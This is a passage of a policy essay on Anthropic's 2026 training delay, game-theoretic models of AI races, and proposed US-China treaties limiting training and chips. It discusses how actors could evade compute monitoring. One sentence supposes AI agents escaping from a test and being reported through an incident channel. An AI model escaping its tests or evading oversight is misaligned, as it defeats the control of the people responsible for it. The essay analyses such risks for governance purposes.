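The last row matters most. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but the company decides what would satisfy it. If it published its standard beforehand, evaluators could judge whether training began because the work was finished or because the date had arrived. Amodei reports that staff have found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems, but the count doesn't show how many were serious or how many remain.

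An outsider would also want to know whether the delay was real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs and be using its chips for later training stages. Another replied that someone would probably expose such a deception. Embedded evaluators could settle this by looking at plans from before the decision and at how Anthropic used the chips reserved for November.

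Larsen and Dean propose making such checks routine. Each company would log every job its chips run, including the chip-hours, type of work, model and data. An independent auditor would check the log, and the company would publish the share of computing used for each activity. A company could cheat by labeling capabilities research as something else. They concede in their full proposal that the basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing, a company that reported 15% for capabilities could be using as much as 21%.

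### Critics who want a full stop

Häggström thinks Amodei's measures are far too small. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After the second essay he changed the 50 to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that six more generations of Claude with a 14-day wait after each would gain 84 days, assuming in Anthropic's favour that nobody makes any progress during the waits. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to four weeks is lower partly because research continues with older models.

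Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. They disagree largely about how quickly safety research could succeed, which is k in the earlier formula for waiting.

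Amodei also argues that Anthropic changes its rivals' behaviour by staying in business. He calls this a "race to the top", in which other companies copy safety practices that attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. This may work for practices that are easy to copy, but it is less clear that it works for delay, since a rival gains more from a competitor's delay than from copying it. Amodei admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic could run this race from second place and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". Soares, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), is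 unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he thinks anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

### What would happen if Anthropic stopped?

The blogger Scott Alexander defends companies that keep going and opposes a policy he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that if careful companies stop anyway, the race will continue without them and humanity will lose its best chance of surviving it.

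The strength of this argument depends on who would win the race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed about an 80% chance that things would go well if Anthropic built superintelligence quickly, and 60% if another company did. On those figures, if Anthropic would certainly get there first by continuing, stopping would raise the risk of a bad outcome from 20% to 40% unless it led to a general halt. Suppose, for illustration, that a general halt would cut the risk to 5%. Anthropic should then stop only if doing so had more than a 57% chance of causing a general halt. But if Anthropic had only a one-in-three chance of being first, continuing would carry a 33% risk, and stopping would be better even with a 20% chance of causing a halt. This calculation leaves out any effect of Anthropic's progress on its rivals' speed, which would strengthen the case for stopping.

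A lead also helps little if it is too short to use. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes the company's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using its lead for alignment research, but expects that lead to last less than a month. By contrast, the best pause after reaching AGI in the scenario from Bostrom's paper on timing lasted 1.3 years. Buterin's objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) is more basic. He thinks the plan differs from an openly nationalist race for AI mainly in tone, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before anyone else does.

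*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests a compromise that avoids much of Alexander's objection. A frontier laboratory would publicly stop its capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products, then resume if other companies did not follow. It could define the pause to suit its own organisation, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. It would risk only the lead it lost while waiting. The hard part is deciding when the attempt has failed, and Irving doubts that companies are good at acting on such ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's delay resembles a very mild version of this proposal, except that it stops only one training run while other capabilities research continues.

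### The stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei's essay appeared eleven days later. The listing raised $81 billion, which made it the largest on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Critics had already called the June proposal cover for the listing, The Executive Brief reports, and others suspected Anthropic of using frightening predictions as marketing or of seeking rules that would protect its position.

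Companies can have commercial reasons to welcome regulation. A large company can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a small one, and a reputation for safety helps to sell AI to cautious customers. The shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's price is poor evidence. But some of Amodei's proposals would be expensive for Anthropic. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that only wanted protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite.

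Motives also matter less than effects. Even if the delay was partly for show, it helped as long as the security team used the six weeks. The listing matters more for what happens next, because shareholders will see the cost of a longer delay in lost sales, while most of the benefit will go to other people.

### Losing to less careful rivals

Some critics think even a six-week delay helps competitors too much. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts the usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, so the commercial cost can be large even though dangerous capabilities arrive only days later. Constantin reports that one day before Amodei's essay,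 Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's latest leap.

Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while American companies take reasonable precautions. Parrack (2026) supports this in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the main American advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power, and that this matters more than a few months of research. As AI takes over more research, that computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, by leaving them weaker models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

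These arguments support a slowdown by all American companies better than a delay by one. Anthropic's closest rivals are also American and have access to the same kinds of chips, so the national advantage in computing doesn't protect Anthropic from them. And a Chinese company that wanted to copy the best American model could copy OpenAI's while Anthropic waited.

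## Getting rivals to accept the same limits

When one company slows down alone, it gives its rivals time to catch up. If all of them accepted the same limits, none would fall behind by slowing down, but each would have a reason to break the limits in secret. The United States and China face the same problem on a larger scale.

### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Taking precautions slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to build a safe AI first as to build one itself. At 1, it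 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

For illustration, suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each has a capability between 0 and 1 that nobody knows in advance. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. A team that then lowers its safety by one percentage point wins about one point more often. Those extra wins only count if they are safe, so the team gains one point multiplied by the safety level. It also loses half a point, because its own safety matters only when it wins, which is half the time. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

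The same reasoning gives a formula for other cases:

chance of disaster = 1 − 1 ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

| Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 56% | 73% |
| 0.5 | None | 33% | 60% |

When both hostile teams cut safety, neither gains, since each still wins half the time. If both were fully careful, each would have a 50% chance of a safe victory instead of 25%. But a promise to be careful would not hold by itself. If one team kept the promise, the other could lower its safety to 0.82, win two races in three and raise its chance of a safe victory to 54%.

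Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability before choosing, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%. A weak team knows that it can win only by taking risks, and a strong one has to allow for that. If they also learn each other's capability, the average stays at 67%, but the danger is greatest in close races. A team that leads by 0.5 can choose a safety level of 0.5 without falling behind, while a team that leads by 0.1 can choose only 0.1. Public rankings of frontier models, which show companies that they are a few months apart, may therefore do some harm unless an agreement limits how the companies use the information.

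### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In this model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while one that pauses never does but is slower. A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. If W is 1 and C is 2, defeat is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −2, which is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.

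A state prefers to pause, given that its rival is pausing, if:

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × L − 1

Here L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and how. With W at 1, σ at 0.1 and two equal states, C has to be at least 1.6. A state that expects its rival to race needs a much higher C, at least 8.9, to pause.

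Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. Their formulas give these results for W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equal states | One state has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
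| 2.5 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A pause is easier to sustain if winning matters less or success is more uncertain. Lowering W to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 cuts the threshold for a joint pause between equals from 1.6 to about 0.8.

In the Trust world, the payoffs also determine how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause itself. It must be at least 79% sure when C is 2, 48% sure when C is 3, and 20% sure when C is 5. Inspections are therefore most valuable when states are moderately worried, because very worried states can manage with poor inspections and unworried ones won't pause however good the inspections are.

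The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, and a lower figure weakens the case. If racing carried a 5% risk and gained correspondingly less speed, the threshold for a joint pause would rise to 2.9. The model also lets each state choose only once, but real governments could pause for a year and then reconsider.

### When only one state is worried

The formulas assume that catastrophe is equally costly to both states, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work. Giving each of two equal states its own value of C shows how much depends on this assumption (the values are illustrative):

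| State A's C | State B's C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Both pause if they trust each other |
| 5 | 1 | Both race |
| 10 | 1 | A pauses and B races |
| 10 | 2 | Both pause |

In the second row, A would join a moratorium, but B would race whatever A did, so A races too. In the third row, A is so afraid that it pauses even though B races. Its pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, and B now wins 82% of the time. A joint pause requires even the less worried state to pass the lower threshold. It may also require each state to know what the other believes, because a government that wrongly thinks its rival is unafraid will race.

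Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of government safety institutes. This is good evidence that researchers and the public are worried, but weaker evidence about the few people who would decide on a moratorium. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. This is a reason to check the paper's inputs, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

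Most people would presumably say that human extinction is far more than 1.6 times as bad as losing a race. Governments that race anyway probably do so because they doubt that extinction is likely. Evidence about the probability of losing control could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than further argument about how terrible extinction would be.

### What a treaty would limit

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. People could still use existing models and develop specialised AI, such as self-driving cars.

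| What the agreement limits | Rule | What inspectors could see | What could slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² | What the chips in monitored buildings are doing | Training on hidden chips |
| Chips | No more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored buildings | New chips leaving the factories, electricity use, suspicious sites | Smaller groups of chips, and older chips that nobody has found |
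| Research | Ban on work that advances general AI or undermines verification | Researchers' jobs, and the methods in approved training runs | Ideas that people test on small machines |

The training limit is strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit for a new model. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect many universities and small companies as well as the leading laboratories.

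Chip registration would begin at the factories, because few companies can make advanced chips. Finding the chips already sold would be harder, and would take sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what each chip was doing. To enforce the research ban, inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills, and check approved training runs for unfamiliar algorithms, which would be evidence that someone had broken the ban.

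Suppose an H100 averages roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Nobody would have to put sixteen of them in a monitored building, yet they could perform about 10²² operations in two weeks and reach the banned level in four years. Sixty-three could reach it in one year and would cost about $2 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations in a year would take about 6,300 chips, $200 million and enough electricity for a small town. The rules would be good at detecting the large projects that matter most today, but a wealthy criminal could probably exceed the strict limit unnoticed.

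### What better algorithms would let through

Like any fixed compute threshold, the chip limit gives less protection each year as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly rate, which Scher and colleagues also use, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to keep the same protection. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

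This is their reason for banning research as well as large training runs. If the ban slowed progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year (an illustrative rate), the limit would take 15 years to fall to one chip instead of two and a half. A single discovery could still cut much of that time. The transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get no warning of a discovery like that.

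The draft is also becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before AI could substantially automate AI research, because after that a treaty would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that this point is close or already past. Inspectors can interview ten thousand researchers, but would find it much harder to tell whether ten thousand AI agents were improving an ordinary program or a training algorithm. A treaty signed in 2027 would need rules for AI agents, which the 2025 draft mostly lacks.

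### Enforcement and breakout

For countries outside the agreement, Scher and colleagues propose export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions, and finally whatever means governments have to disrupt a project. These measures might work against a small country that depends on imported chips, but they are less convincing against China or the United States, which would run the agreement through a joint council. If either of them left, the other's main threat would be to resume its own development.

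Either country could resume training very quickly, because the agreement lets countries keep their chips. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents in monitored buildings and expels the inspectors. At the rate assumed earlier, it could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 23 days. Foreign governments would know about the breach immediately but would have only about three weeks to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time to respond to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of today's AI, and governments would be less likely to sign.

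### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to restrain rivals in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through espionage and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by striking data centres. They argued that since each state would expect this, none would try. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

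The great advantage of deterrence over a moratorium is that states needn't agree about the danger of losing control. A government that thinks superintelligence would be perfectly obedient has even more reason to stop an enemy from getting it first. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state races to gain speed. If sabotage removed that gain, a state facing an equal rival that pauses would get 0.425 from racing and 0.5 from pausing, even with C at zero.

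However, deterrence requires each side to recognise a dangerous project in time. This is harder than recognising a nuclear attack, because a training run for a superintelligence looks much like one for a better chatbot, and recursive self-improvement might need no new building. The risk of a mistaken attack also accumulates over time. If there is a 5% chance each year that a government attacks a harmless data centre, the chance of at least one such attack in a decade is about 40%. Deterrence thus replaces some of the step risk of building superintelligence with a state risk of war. Inspections would make deterrence safer, because a government that can see inside a data centre is less likely to attack it by mistake.

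### A negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development without stopping it. Its *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario, known as Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal under which both countries regulate frontier AI together, so neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. Governments and auditors would track large data centres and the main flows of chips, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would continue "scaling slowly and safely".

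With Binder's numbers from the earlier formula for waiting, a ten-year delay lowers total risk from 10% to 4.7% if safety research continues at the same rate. Plan A would also keep more of AI's benefits than a halt. But it is harder to verify, because inspectors have to judge whether each large training run is within the agreed pace, whereas under a halt any such run is a violation. A country that broke Plan A in 2035 would also start from much better models than one that broke a halt.

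Lifland would accept either a slowdown or a halt. If China refused both and was determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback makes the initial pause less risky, but it depends on American officials recognising that negotiations have failed while the United States still has a lead.

### What companies and governments have signed

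The agreements of autumn 2026 are far weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
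- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor checks them too.
- A committee of independent directors oversees the process and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't limit training, chips or the pace of research. In the race model, the accord could help if its audits made it harder for companies to neglect safety unnoticed, because each company would then have less reason to fear that its rivals were doing so. But a company that failed an audit would face no legal penalty under the accord, and no Chinese company signed. The accord could also do harm if Congress treated it as a substitute for law.

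The two governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout.

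Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a broader agreement on safety but gives no terms. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expect to meet again in Miami in December.

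None of this restricts development, and the American government says it doesn't want a global body to restrict it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, while Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi's statements may reflect real concern, but they also suit a country that is behind and wants looser chip controls.

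The incident channel could still matter, because a joint pause depends on what each government believes about the danger and the other's intentions. If one country's AI agents escaped from a test and it promptly told the other, both would learn something about the risk, and the warned country would have some evidence of the other's good faith. Roytburg reports that Amodei suggested a similar progression to the UN Security Council. Countries would start with limits that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify one another's promises.

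American chip policy has mixed effects on such a deal. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a larger American lead makes it safer for the United States to pause but gives China more reason to race. When the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 88%, the laggard's threshold for joining a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6. Chip controls might still help negotiations if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections.

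### Cheating, power, lost benefits and authoritarian rivals

Many people object that China, or the United States, would cheat. Plan A estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. In response, a reader commented on the AI Futures Project blog that China would benefit from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. That is true only if the deal slows America more than China. A verified agreement would also stop China's open projects, which use far more computing than it could hide. With 1% of the country's chips, for example, a secret project would need a year to do what all the chips could do in four days. The objection is much stronger against an agreement without inspections, or one that ignores algorithms.

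Others fear that the agreement itself would concentrate power, since governments would track every large group of chips and monitor thousands of researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse this, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time to prevent a danger that better-targeted laws might have dealt with later.

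How much benefit is lost depends on which agreement governments choose. A halt would delay new medicines that only more capable AI could discover, and Bostrom's calculations show how much that delay can matter to people alive now. Plan A would give up much less. Rodriguez and Cox report that economic growth would still roughly double every year in the scenario, although this is the scenario's own assumption.

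Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would build AI first is a strong argument against stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries only a couple of years before someone else did. The argument is weaker against an agreement that also binds China. Even then, the United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and the two countries might be about equal when the agreement ended or collapsed. In the race models, races between equals are the most dangerous. Before either country stopped, negotiators would therefore need to settle how and at what pace development would resume.
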